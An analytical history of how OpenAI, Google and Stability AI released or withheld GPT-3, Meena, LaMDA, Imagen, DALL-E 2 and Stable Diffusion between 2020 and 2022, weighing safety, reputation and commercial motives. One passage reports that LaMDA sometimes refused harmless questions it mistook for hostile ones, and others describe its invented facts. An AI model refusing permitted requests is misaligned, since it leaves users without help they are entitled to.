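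OpenAI ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021, 17 months after launch, and said progress on its safeguards had made this possible. The safeguards it listed included a free content filter, monitoring for misuse, and models that followed instructions better (OpenAI, 2021). It banned nine kinds of content, including political campaigning, malware and adult material. It said it banned adult material because its system could not yet reliably separate harmful uses from acceptable ones. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) noted that developers in some countries, including Cuba, Iran and Russia, still could not sign up.

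The record of changes in OpenAI's *Usage policies*, together with its announcements, shows the controls tightening and then loosening:

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | OpenAI vets each user of the private test |
| By September 2020 | Developers need approval before an application goes live |
| February 2021 | OpenAI makes clear that it forbids generators of tweets and Instagram posts |
| November 2021 | The waiting list ends and OpenAI publishes rules on content |
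| 25 October 2022 | Developers still submit applications but need not wait for approval |
| 9 November 2022 | Developers no longer have to register applications |

None of these controls would have worked on published weights, since OpenAI would have had no requests to monitor and no accounts to close. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI cited its work with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using the later models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that hackers with the weights could have continued on their own hardware. The argument is sound, but the example does not show how much losing their accounts hindered the hackers.

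Gated access was therefore a middle course between withholding a model and publishing it. OpenAI could not take back a version of GPT-2 once it was published, but it could admit users to GPT-3 in stages, study how they used it, and change the rules before admitting more. This meant that OpenAI had to keep deciding who could use the model and for what.

### The Microsoft licence

On 22 September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, which had invested a billion dollars in it the year before. Microsoft (2020) announced that it was licensing the model "exclusively", to use in its own products and to build new ones for its customers. But OpenAI (2020) left out the word "exclusively" and stressed that the deal would not affect anyone's access through the API.

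Both descriptions can be true if the exclusivity applied to the technology behind the API. A Microsoft spokesperson told the technology site Gizmodo that the licence gave the company "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model", so that it could build the model's abilities directly into its products. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Lands Exclusive License for OpenAI’s Astonishing GPT-3 Model* reported that the price was undisclosed and that Microsoft had not explained the limits of its exclusivity. In Gizmodo's view, the aim was to shut out competitors, above all Amazon.

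The licence changed whom OpenAI was withholding GPT-3 from. Until September, OpenAI could present the API as applying the same rules to everybody. Afterwards, Microsoft could work with the model's internals, while academics, start-ups and rival companies could only send it text. OpenAI might have trusted Microsoft to use the model safely, but safety does not require an exclusive licence. Commercial motives explain the exclusivity much more easily. MIT Technology Review wrote in *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020) that a lab that was supposed to benefit humanity was now benefiting one of the world's richest companies.

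### Dependence and research that others cannot repeat

In October 2020 researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises the discussion. Participants agreed that OpenAI could constrain the model more easily through an API than by publishing it. But they asked who would get access and why, and how a large community of outsiders could test the model for dangers. Some doubted that a company like OpenAI had the standing to decide for society which biases to correct. Two of the summary's four authors had worked on it while at OpenAI, so the company knew of these objections early.

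For businesses, the main drawback was that a firm building a product on GPT-3 depended on OpenAI's prices, rules and continued approval, and had to send its customers' text to OpenAI's servers. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks gave Fortune (2025) the example of a financial company that might not want its data to leave its own systems. A firm that had its own copy of the weights and could afford to run the model would have none of these problems.

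For researchers, the API made some experiments impossible and others hard to repeat. According to an AIhub summary of the API's documentation, early users could choose among four models of different sizes but could not fine-tune any of them, although OpenAI's announcement had advertised training on a user's own examples. Researchers also could not look inside the network to see how it produced an answer. OpenAI told users that it was constantly upgrading the technology, which made earlier results harder to reproduce. Years later, the journalist Karen Hao made a broader complaint to Brodsky, in *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, that outsiders could no longer see what was in OpenAI's training data.

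OpenAI replied in part that publishing GPT-3 would have helped its critics less than they thought, since few could have run a model of that size. It also offered researchers special access and, by 2022, subsidised use. These measures helped researchers study GPT-3's output but not its internal workings. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that published weights make that kind of research easier. A year later its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing its technology, according to Fortune. By then OpenAI was planning to publish a model's weights again, under pressure from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, so his remark is weak evidence of what OpenAI believed in 2020.

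### What misuse OpenAI found

The API let OpenAI see what people did with the model, which it had not been able to do with GPT-2. The misuse it caught, such as medical spam and racist role-play, was much broader than the disinformation it had feared in 2019.

OpenAI had designed its defences for a different threat. It had worried about long misleading articles, like those propagandists had written by hand, so it had capped the length of GPT-3's output. When it allowed a few customers longer outputs, it found that the caps had made little difference to how often people broke the rules. It had also been slow to act on some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. It had filtered toxic material out of GPT-3's training text less aggressively than it might have because it had thought of the model as an internal research project, not a product.

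Someone at the October 2020 workshop had already raised this possibility. Tamkin and colleagues recorded the question of whether to worry less about state propaganda and more about people using such models to produce cheap spam for profit.

These findings are the best argument for gated access, since OpenAI could hardly have learned them if it had published the weights. They are weaker evidence that the fear of disinformation was mistaken. OpenAI vetted its early users and banned political campaigning, so propagandists may have stayed away or hidden their purpose well, and OpenAI could count only the misuse it caught. It did not publish how many people it had cut off for each offence, though it was considering doing so, and outsiders could not check its account.

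### Was this still restraint?

OpenAI lost no sales by keeping GPT-3's weights private, and publishing them would have let other companies sell the same model. The decision is therefore poor evidence of restraint, even if OpenAI would have made it on safety grounds alone. The business it turned away is better evidence. OpenAI refused to allow products that people plainly wanted to build, such as tweet generators, and kept developers waiting for more than a year. A shortage of computers may partly explain the wait, but it does not explain the ban on particular uses.

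OpenAI argued in 2022 that safety and revenue often pointed the same way. It had developed its InstructGPT models, versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, for safety research, and customers much preferred them. The rate limits it had introduced to curb spam also helped customers control their spending. OpenAI admitted that the two aims could conflict, as with fully automated copywriting, which helps the people who use it but may fill the internet with bad text. The company allowed copywriting tools anyway, and in January 2022 it simplified the rules for them.

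OpenAI showed restraint in how it let people use GPT-3, but much less in how fast it brought the technology to market. VentureBeat reported that more than 300 applications were using the model by March 2021. OpenAI also did not try to avoid a race. It had published GPT-3's design and scores, and other groups were soon building open models to match it. Its most demanding safeguard, the review of applications, was in place for about two years. OpenAI replaced it with automated and manual monitoring three weeks before it launched ChatGPT.

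## Google's unreleased chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, 2020 to 2022

While OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, Google was developing chatbots that almost nobody outside the company could use. It published a paper on the first, Meena, in January 2020. In May 2021 it announced a much larger successor, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). The public could not use either until August 2022, when Google let small groups try LaMDA in three limited demonstrations.

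### From side project to Meena

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, which Google owns, began the chatbot project in about 2018 as a side project. He wanted a program to imitate human conversation more closely than any before it. Most of what outsiders know about the project's internal history comes from *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report that Fox Business republished. It relied largely on unnamed current and former employees. By then, ChatGPT's success had made those who had pushed for a release look far-sighted, so the employees' accounts deserve some caution.

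*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters that Google trained for 30 days on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. Each of the 867 million training examples paired a reply with up to seven preceding messages. The developers first removed messages that contained links, that came from accounts with "bot" in the name, or that an automatic classifier flagged as offensive.

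To score Meena, the researchers paid online workers to judge whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. They averaged the percentages of sensible and specific replies to get the sensibleness and specificity average, or SSA. The specificity test was necessary because a dull reply can still make sense. The researchers built a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok", and workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for Microsoft's DialoGPT. But none of the bot's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

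In the main test, workers chatted with each bot about anything they liked for at least 14 turns. Meena scored 79%, and people talking to each other scored 86%. Two older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, both scored 56%, DialoGPT scored 48%, and Microsoft's Chinese chatbot XiaoIce scored 31%. Some of Meena's lead may have come from how Google tested the other bots. Microsoft had not released DialoGPT's code for generating text, so Google's researchers wrote a substitute. They tested XiaoIce through a limited public version, on accounts that several volunteers shared.

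Meena reached 79% only after two changes to how it produced replies. Without them it scored 72%, and about a third of its conversations became repetitive towards the end. In one, it kept replying that it would love to go to Japan, even after the person accused it of lying. Adjusting how the program chose its words raised the score to 74%, and a rule that deleted repetitive replies raised it to 79%. The researchers acknowledged that their fixed set of test conversations contained no factual questions or simple arithmetic, and that the free conversations might be too short to cover a subject in depth. Meena was therefore close to human performance at short, casual conversation, but people later wanted ChatGPT to do much more.

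Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* that Google was not offering a public research demonstration of Meena because it still had to deal with safety and bias. They said Google was considering publishing the model's weights and might do so within months, but it never did.

This is an odd order of preference for a company worried mainly about misuse, because a lab can shut down a demonstration but cannot recall published weights. It makes more sense if Google worried about what Meena might say to the public under Google's name, though the researchers may simply have trusted other researchers more than they trusted the public. Google was not trying to avoid a race either, since it published Meena's design and scores. It also reported that versions of the model that predicted text better held better conversations, which showed other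 developers how to improve their own chatbots.

### How LaMDA worked

Noam Shazeer joined the project, which the team renamed LaMDA. He had helped to invent the transformer, the network design that GPT-3 also uses. At Google's annual conference in May 2021, chief executive Sundar Pichai played two recorded conversations in which LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. In *LaMDA*, the blog post announcing the model, Google called reducing the risks of bias, hateful language and misinformation its highest priority and gave no release date.

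*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described the method eight months later. The largest version of the model had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. The researchers trained it on 1.56 trillion words, nearly 40 times as many as Meena's training data contained. Half the text was dialogue from public forums, and the rest included web pages, Wikipedia and material from programming sites.

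Google then fine-tuned LaMDA on human judgements. Paid workers held thousands of conversations with it, sometimes deliberately trying to provoke it, and other workers rated its replies. The model learned from these ratings to predict how people would rate a new reply. When a user typed something, LaMDA generated several possible replies, discarded those it predicted people would find unsafe, and ranked the others by quality, with sensibleness counting three times as much as either specificity or interest.

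LaMDA could also check its facts with a search system, a calculator and a translator. When a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, for example, LaMDA drafted a reply that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. This was almost certainly false, because Miró's active years ended before Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions. LaMDA searched for the two names together, found no support for the claim, and replaced it with the fact that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement. It could make up to four searches before replying.

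Thoppilan and colleagues tested several sizes of the model with and without fine-tuning:

| Share of replies rated | 137 billion parameters, not fine-tuned | 2 billion, fine-tuned | 137 billion, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2% | 81.8% | 92.3% |
| Specific | 49.8% | 74.8% | 79.0% |
| Interesting | 15.8% | 23.4% | 25.7% |
| Safe | 88.0% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| Backed by a known source, among replies making factual claims | 57.9% | 53.0% | 73.2% |

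Fine-tuning improved LaMDA's safety more than increasing its size did. The smallest fine-tuned model was safer than the largest model without fine-tuning, and the human ratings amounted to less than 0.001% of the training data. Google could therefore make a chatbot much safer with fairly little human-rated data, but it had not found a way to make one reliable. LaMDA's score on a safety test that used provocative conversations implies that it gave about 70 unsafe replies in 1,458 turns. More than a quarter of its factual replies had no known source. On both measures it remained well behind the human crowdworkers, who could look things up.

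The paper gives examples of these failures. LaMDA correctly told a user that there was no evidence Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon, then claimed that he had brought back rocks from it. When a user asked how many of 184,624 apples remained after giving away 18,371, it answered 164,292, and when the user reworded the question slightly, it answered 6. The correct answer is 166,253. It also advised someone who felt depressed to watch stand-up comedy and forget about it. Thoppilan and colleagues described their work as a recipe for eventually making products, and did not present this version as finished.

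### The requests Google refused

The team wanted to release Meena, at least in the limited way OpenAI had released GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Meena until 2020, told the Wall Street Journal that Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Google had adopted those principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work for the US military.

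De Freitas and Shazeer kept trying, asking Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, then to build it into Google Assistant, the voice helper on phones and speakers, and later to offer a public demonstration. The Assistant team experimented with using LaMDA to answer questions, but executives would not approve a demonstration. More than 500 million people used Assistant every month. If each had received one LaMDA reply a month, and one reply in 10,000 had been unsafe, Google would have been responsible for more than 50,000 unsafe replies a month.

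Google was also in a public dispute about the risks of such models. Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI ethics, said in late 2020 that Google had fired her after she refused to retract a paper on those risks and complained to colleagues about it. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. After this dispute, a chatbot that showed the faults Gebru had warned about would have embarrassed Google even more.

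When De Freitas and Shazeer prepared to leave, Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but he did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and in November incorporated Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, where users talk to chatbots playing figures such as Socrates. In an interview posted in January 2023, Shazeer said they had decided "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". He was selling a rival product by then, so he had good reason to present start-ups as the better place to build one. But the pair had left secure jobs at Google a year before ChatGPT appeared, which is strong evidence that they believed people wanted such a chatbot and that Google would not release LaMDA soon.

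Their departure does not show that Google was wrong to refuse, because a chatbot that plays Socrates can invent things without misleading many people, while a Google assistant that does so is faulty. But Google had similar uses for LaMDA. Kantrowitz reports in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* that Nemade's team had considered giving video game characters complex personalities, and that Google never released LaMDA for that either.

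### Blake Lemoine and the claim of sentience

LaMDA became famous in June 2022, when Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, told the Washington Post that the chatbot was sentient (Tiku, *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, 2022). Lemoine compared LaMDA to a human child. Google said he was mistaken and put him on paid leave after he went public, according to Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022). By the end of July, Google had fired him, saying he had broken its employment and data-security rules.

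LaMDA's training offers a simpler explanation for what Lemoine saw. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022), a paper on whether language models can be conscious, says LaMDA learned from informal text and example conversations. People in online forums often discuss their feelings and memories, so a model trained to continue their conversations will describe feelings and memories too. When a user asked whether it had ever bullied anyone, LaMDA apologised to a girl called Heather for insulting her hair in first grade. Google's factual test did not penalise such inventions, because the researchers had exempted claims the model made as an imaginary person.

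Thoppilan and colleagues had warned in January that people might attribute a personality to such systems, and that this could lead to deception or manipulation. Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was sentient is quite good evidence that the warning was justified, though it does little to show he was right. If a member of Google's own Responsible AI group could form this belief, many members of the public could too.

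According to Fortune (2022), Lemoine also told Business Insider that LaMDA discriminated against people of some races and religions. He said its developers could not see such problems because they had never been poor or lived in communities of colour. Google's own testers confirmed part of his complaint later that year, when they found that the model could stereotype people by gender or cultural background.

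According to Lemoine, Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference, but decided against it because his conclusions were already causing controversy inside the company. Nobody else has publicly confirmed this, and Lemoine had an interest in showing that his concerns had mattered. The claim is at least plausible, since Google announced a very limited trial of LaMDA at that conference.

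### The AI Test Kitchen

In August 2022, Google opened a trial of LaMDA to small groups of Android users in the United States through an app called AI Test Kitchen, according to Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot*. Others could join a waiting list. The app limited users to three demonstrations. In the first, they named a place and LaMDA described it imaginatively. In the second, they gave it a goal, which it divided into smaller tasks. The third was a conversation about dogs, in which LaMDA was supposed to return to dogs whenever the user changed the subject.

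Google (2022) explained these limits when it extended the trial to New Zealand that October. It had been testing LaMDA internally for a year and had recently asked experts to attack it, who found subtle harmful replies that earlier tests had missed. The model also sometimes failed to answer harmless questions because it could not tell them from hostile ones. Google had added filters for personal information and for sexual, hateful, violent and illegal content, but acknowledged that the risk was reduced, not eliminated.

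Google had a recent example of the risks of releasing a chatbot. Meta's BlenderBot 3 produced racist statements soon after its release, according to the Washington Examiner article *Google to host public tests of AI that engineer alleged was sentient*.

In the October post, Google described outside feedback as the most helpful next step for improving LaMDA. It asked users to mark bad replies as offensive, off topic or untrue. This was sensible but late, since OpenAI had been learning from GPT-3's outside users since June 2020. During those two years, Google had relied on its own staff and paid workers for feedback, and it could learn little from its narrow demonstrations about how people would use a chatbot that discussed anything.

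### How Google's people explained the delay

In early December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's launch, Google employees asked at a staff meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that Google had similar capabilities but that mistakes would hurt it more, because people had to be able to trust its answers (CNBC report, reposted by Newsio, 2022). Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* quotes Dean as saying that Google had more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and was therefore moving more conservatively. Both men had reason to convince worried staff that Google had chosen to wait and had not fallen behind. But they spoke before Google had a rival product to promote, and Dean openly named the company's reputation as a reason.

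Google gave a slightly different explanation three months later, when it was preparing to release Bard. A spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product safe for people to use every day. Google also said that it often reconsidered its conditions for releasing products, and that it wanted testers to have Bard, even if it was not perfect, because there was now so much excitement. Google's standard for release therefore depended partly on what its competitors were doing.

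Nemade gave his fullest account to Kantrowitz in October 2023. He said Google withheld the chatbot because it feared bad publicity and remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had launched in 2016 and quickly withdrawn after users provoked it into supporting Hitler. He thought OpenAI cared much less about publicity, and he was convinced that Google would have kept its chatbot private if OpenAI had not forced it to act. Nemade had been the chatbot's first product manager, and his own work looks better if executives' timidity was the only thing that kept it from succeeding. He also stopped working on it in 2020, so he is a good witness to the refusal to release Meena but a weaker one to decisions about LaMDA in 2021 and 2022.

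Pichai discussed the subject again in April 2026 on Stripe co-founder John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint. He said Google had already conceived of ChatGPT as a product, in the form of LaMDA. But in 2022 Google had no complete version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that adjusts a model to produce the kinds of replies people prefer. He remembered the version he saw as "a lot more toxic" and said Google could not possibly have released it then. He also thought the company's experience with Search had given it a higher standard for quality.

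Pichai had more than three years of hindsight and an obvious interest in denying that Google had missed its chance. The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) presented his remarks as a defence of a deliberate delay, but he was less confident on the podcast. He suggested that OpenAI had been lucky to see how useful its models were for programming, where improvement between generations was clearer, and that Google might have missed this signal. That part of his account is more credible because it goes against his interest.

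### Which explanation fits best

Of the possible reasons Google withheld its chatbots, unsafe and false output has the most support from before ChatGPT's launch. Google gave this reason in 2020, 2021 and 2022, published the failures in detail, and spent much of that time working to reduce them. But it cannot fully explain the delay, because Google released Bard while its models still invented facts. In early 2023, people who had used tools built on LaMDA's technology told the Wall Street Journal that some of the tools had recommended restaurants that did not exist.

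Fear for Google's reputation explains more of its caution. OpenAI and Google both had models that produced false and offensive text, but Google had more to lose because billions of users expected correct answers from it. Tay had shown how quickly a chatbot could embarrass a famous company. Dean, who defended Google's caution, and Nemade, who criticised it, agreed that reputation was important. The same fear can explain why Google hurried once ChatGPT was popular, since having no chatbot had also become embarrassing.

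The evidence that Google was protecting its search advertising is weaker. Unnamed employees told the Wall Street Journal that executives worried about this business, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. De Freitas and Shazeer had told colleagues that chatbots would transform how people searched the internet. After ChatGPT appeared, a Morgan Stanley analyst said investors feared that language models would take market share from Google, according to TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times*.

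A worry about advertising probably strengthened executives' caution about LaMDA, but it is unlikely to have started it. Google had already refused to release Meena, which was built for casual conversation and threatened Search much less, and in 2022 it also withheld Imagen, an image generator. It had been demonstrating search results with generated answers internally since early 2022, which suggests that it was at least preparing to change Search. However, executives would have had little reason to put a worry about advertising in writing.

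The remaining explanation is that the chatbots were not good enough to be products. This was clearly true of Meena and of the version of LaMDA that Thoppilan and colleagues described. It is less convincing for late 2022, because Google opened Bard to the public, using a lightweight version of LaMDA, less than four months after ChatGPT launched. Google may have improved the model a great deal in that time, but it had also decided to accept more faults. Quality and reputation are hard to separate because Google was judging whether the model was good enough to carry its name.

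Google probably had safety and quality problems that would have justified a delay in 2020 and 2021. Concern for its reputation then made it unwilling to run even a small open trial, which might have helped it solve those problems sooner.

### Was LaMDA as good as ChatGPT?

Kantrowitz wrote that Google had a chatbot as good as ChatGPT, and perhaps better, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Nobody has published enough evidence to establish this. Thoppilan and colleagues compared LaMDA with smaller and less trained versions of itself and with paid workers. They did not compare it with GPT-3, and ChatGPT did not yet exist. Their scores for sensible and interesting conversation also leave out much of what people used ChatGPT for, such as drafting documents and writing programs.

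Google used the name "LaMDA" for several systems. The model Pichai demonstrated in 2021, the one in the 2022 paper, the improved one in AI Test Kitchen and the lightweight one behind Bard may have differed considerably in ability. A fair test would compare the best version Google's staff could use in November 2022 with the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched that month. Both would receive the same requests, including long conversations, factual questions, programming tasks and attempts to provoke harmful replies, and people would judge the answers without knowing which system had written them.

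The available evidence suggests that LaMDA was close to ChatGPT in conversation but behind it as a general assistant. LaMDA could search for information, which ChatGPT could not do at launch, and its replies were fluent enough to persuade Lemoine. But in one of the 2022 paper's examples, it left out the main part of a short program a user had requested. Pichai recalls that LaMDA in 2022 lacked the full training from human feedback that OpenAI gave ChatGPT.

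It is easier to show that Google was ahead of what the public could use than that it was ahead of OpenAI. In 2021 Google had a chatbot trained specifically for conversation, while OpenAI's approved customers could use GPT-3, a larger model without that training. Whether Google was ahead of OpenAI depends on what OpenAI was running privately at the time, and the claims that Google led come mostly from people who had worked on its chatbot.

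## Imagen and the release of image generators in 2022

Google treated its image generators much as it treated LaMDA. In May 2022 it published a paper on Imagen, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, but did not release the model. A month earlier, OpenAI had begun letting a few hundred people use a similar model, DALL-E 2. In August a start-up called Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, another such model. The three organisations' decisions are easier to compare than most because they had comparable technology within a few months of one another.

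### How a diffusion model makes a picture

All three are diffusion models. To train one, developers mix a captioned picture with random noise and have a neural network estimate the original from the noisy version and the caption. The noisy version is z = αx + σε, where x is the picture, ε is the noise, and α and σ set the amount of each. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and x, over millions of pictures and many levels of noise.

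To make a picture, a program starts from pure noise and a caption. A neural network estimates what picture the noise might contain, and the program moves a little way towards that estimate. It repeats this until the noise is gone. At each step the network also makes a second estimate without the caption, and the program exaggerates the difference between the two. Stronger exaggeration makes the picture fit the caption better but can give it garish, unnatural colours.

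Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) introduced Imagen in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*. Strongly exaggerating the caption's influence pushed pixel values outside the range found in real pictures, so they rescaled the values at every step. Their main discovery was that enlarging the part of the system that reads the caption improved the pictures more than enlarging the part that draws them. For reading captions, Imagen used T5-XXL, a language model trained on text alone, while DALL-E 2 used a text reader trained on captioned pictures. Imagen first drew a picture 64 pixels square, and two further networks enlarged it to 1,024.

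### How Imagen scored against DALL-E 2

The automatic comparison used COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Google's researchers generated pictures for 30,000 of its captions and calculated the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from a set of real ones. A lower score is better. Imagen scored 7.27 and DALL-E 2 scored 10.39.

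FID does not fully reflect what people see, so the researchers also wrote DrawBench, a test of 200 prompts in 11 categories. Some prompts specify a number of objects or the words on a sign, and others describe absurd scenes, such as a horse riding an astronaut. For each prompt, raters saw eight pictures from each model and chose the better set or neither, with 25 raters in each category. They preferred Imagen's pictures for quality in all 11 categories and for matching the prompt in 7.

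Google designed the test and did not screen out careless raters, but the result was consistent enough to suggest that Imagen was better than the version of DALL-E 2 that OpenAI had shown. Imagen was weakest at drawing people. Asked whether an Imagen picture or a real photograph looked more realistic, raters chose the Imagen picture just under 40% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean they could not tell the difference. The figure rose to about 44% without the captions that mentioned people.

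### Why Google kept Imagen and Parti

Saharia and colleagues announced that Google would not release Imagen's code or a public demo. They feared that people would use the model for harassment and misinformation, and they did not trust its training data, only part of which Google had filtered. Nearly half of the roughly 860 million captioned images came from LAION-400M, a public dataset taken from the web. An outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in that dataset.

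The researchers had also seen bias in Imagen's output in a small internal assessment. The model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when it drew people at work. The researchers left a thorough study for later. They acknowledged the value of outside audits, but outsiders could not audit the model without code or a demonstration.

Google published Imagen's method, including the network's settings and sample code for the new techniques, along with the record scores. As with Meena, this makes it unlikely that Google withheld the model for fear of starting a race. Its stated reasons fit a concern about misuse, but they fit a concern about its reputation equally well, because a biased or pornographic picture would have embarrassed the company whether or not anyone misused it.

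The same policy covered Parti, a second image generator that Google announced in June. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Parti works like a language model. It represents a picture as a sequence of codes and predicts them one after another, as a chatbot predicts words. The largest version had 20 billion parameters and an FID of 7.23, almost the same as Imagen's.

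Google withheld Parti's model, code and data for much the same reasons. Yu and colleagues heavily filtered most of its training data but then added LAION-400M during fine-tuning, which improved performance but led the model to produce sexual or otherwise unsuitable images in some contexts. They ruled out using Parti to generate people, and many of their examples show animals in human roles. They did publish their set of more than 1,600 test prompts. Google added in *How AI creates photorealistic images from text* that it was putting visible watermarks on both models' images and hoped eventually to build products with the models.

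On November 2, Google announced its first plans to give the public limited access to these models. It would add two demos to AI Test Kitchen, the app in which it was already testing LaMDA, according to 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos as Google releases short stories* (2022). In City Dreamer, users would choose a theme such as pumpkins or denim and see buildings in that style. In Wobble, they would design a monster and make it dance. Google described both as coming soon, so the public waited more than five months after the Imagen paper for even limited access.

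### Three policies in one year

| | Google (Imagen) | OpenAI (DALL-E 2) | Stability AI (Stable Diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2022 | April 2022 | August 2022 |
| First outside users | Users of two narrow demonstrations, announced on 2 November | About 400 chosen people, from April | More than 10,000 testers, then just over 1,000 researchers, by mid-August |
| Open to the general public | Not in 2022 | 28 September | 22 August |
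| Weights | Withheld | Withheld | Published |
| Limits on use | A few set choices in place of free prompts | Filters and monitoring on OpenAI's computers | A licence, and a filter that users could adjust |

OpenAI gated access to DALL-E 2 using the approach it had developed for GPT-3. In February it had invited 23 outside researchers to look for faults in the model, and one of their main recommendations was to begin with trusted users only, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* reported that OpenAI capped the first group at 400 so that its staff could review the pictures people made.

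Stability AI gave up nearly all control over its model. Its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* offered the weights and code to anyone, for commercial or private use, under a licence that made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. The model needed 6.9 gigabytes of memory, partly because it worked on a compressed version of each picture, so it could run on a good home graphics card. The download included a filter for unwanted images, but anyone running the model at home could change the filter's settings.

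Stable Diffusion also weakened Google's argument that Imagen was unfit for the public partly because of its LAION data. Stability AI trained its model on images from LAION-5B, a larger collection from the same organisation, and selected them for their beauty, which does little to guard against stereotypes.

### How quickly DALL-E 2 opened

OpenAI went from 400 users to open registration in less than six months:

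| Date in 2022 | Change |
|---|---|
| 18 May | OpenAI starts admitting up to 1,000 new users a week |
| 20 July | It starts inviting a million people, sells extra use and allows commercial use of the pictures |
| By 20 September | It lets users upload and edit pictures of real faces |
| 28 September | It ends the waiting list |
| 3 November | It lets developers build DALL-E into their own products |

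At the May rate, a million invitations would have taken 19 years. In July, OpenAI planned to send them within weeks.

OpenAI gave safety improvements as the reason for each expansion. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) listed more accurate filters, a ban on uploading realistic faces, and a technique that made pictures of people more diverse when a prompt such as "CEO" specified neither race nor gender. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant* reported that only 450 of the first three million pictures had broken the rules, which was some evidence that the early controls had worked. But OpenAI had chosen the early users carefully, so the figure is weak evidence of how a million others would behave.

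The timing of the September changes suggests that competition also mattered. OpenAI dropped its ban on uploading faces within a month of Stable Diffusion's public release and ended the waiting list just over five weeks after the release. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reported that 10,000 testers were already making 1.7 million images a day before the model was public. DALL-E's 1.5 million users were making about 2 million a day in late September, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

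Observers thought OpenAI was under pressure. Slashdot's *Google's Text-To-Image AI Model Imagen* quotes The Verge as writing that OpenAI and Stability AI were "rushing to commercialize" image models. *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (2022) quotes a commenter who said, on the day the waiting list ended, that DALL-E had "missed the boat". These remarks show how outsiders saw the market, but they are weak evidence of why OpenAI acted.

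Stable Diffusion's release cannot explain the earlier steps. The Decoder had reported in the spring that OpenAI expected a larger rollout that summer, and the July expansion came about three weeks before Stability AI released its model even to researchers. OpenAI may have felt some pressure by then, since Tech Brew's *DALL-E 2 now has a million spots up for grabs* (2022) noted that a developer's miniature imitation of DALL-E had gone viral in June. OpenAI also had a simpler commercial motive, because once it was charging $15 for about 460 pictures, keeping people on the waiting list meant turning away customers.

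Competition therefore probably hastened the September changes but did not start the expansion. Lifting the ban on faces is the most suspicious change, because OpenAI had presented the ban as a protection against deceptive images only two months earlier. OpenAI told users it had since built new ways to detect and stop misuse, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022). A release schedule from before 22 August would help settle the question, but OpenAI has not published one.

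### DreamBooth leaves Google in twelve days

On 25 August 2022, three days after Stable Diffusion's release, Google researchers published *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), a method for teaching an image generator what a particular dog or teapot looks like. They developed it on Imagen, which nobody outside Google could use.

The method needs only three to five photographs. The user labels each photograph with a rare, nearly meaningless word and an ordinary one, such as "a [V] dog", then fine-tunes the model on the labelled photographs. The model learns to connect the rare word with the dog in the photographs and can then draw that dog at the Acropolis or getting a haircut. Fine-tuning on so few pictures can also make the model forget what other dogs look like. To prevent this, the researchers had the model generate pictures of ordinary dogs beforehand and trained it on those as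 well. Training Imagen this way took about five minutes on one of Google's specialised chips.

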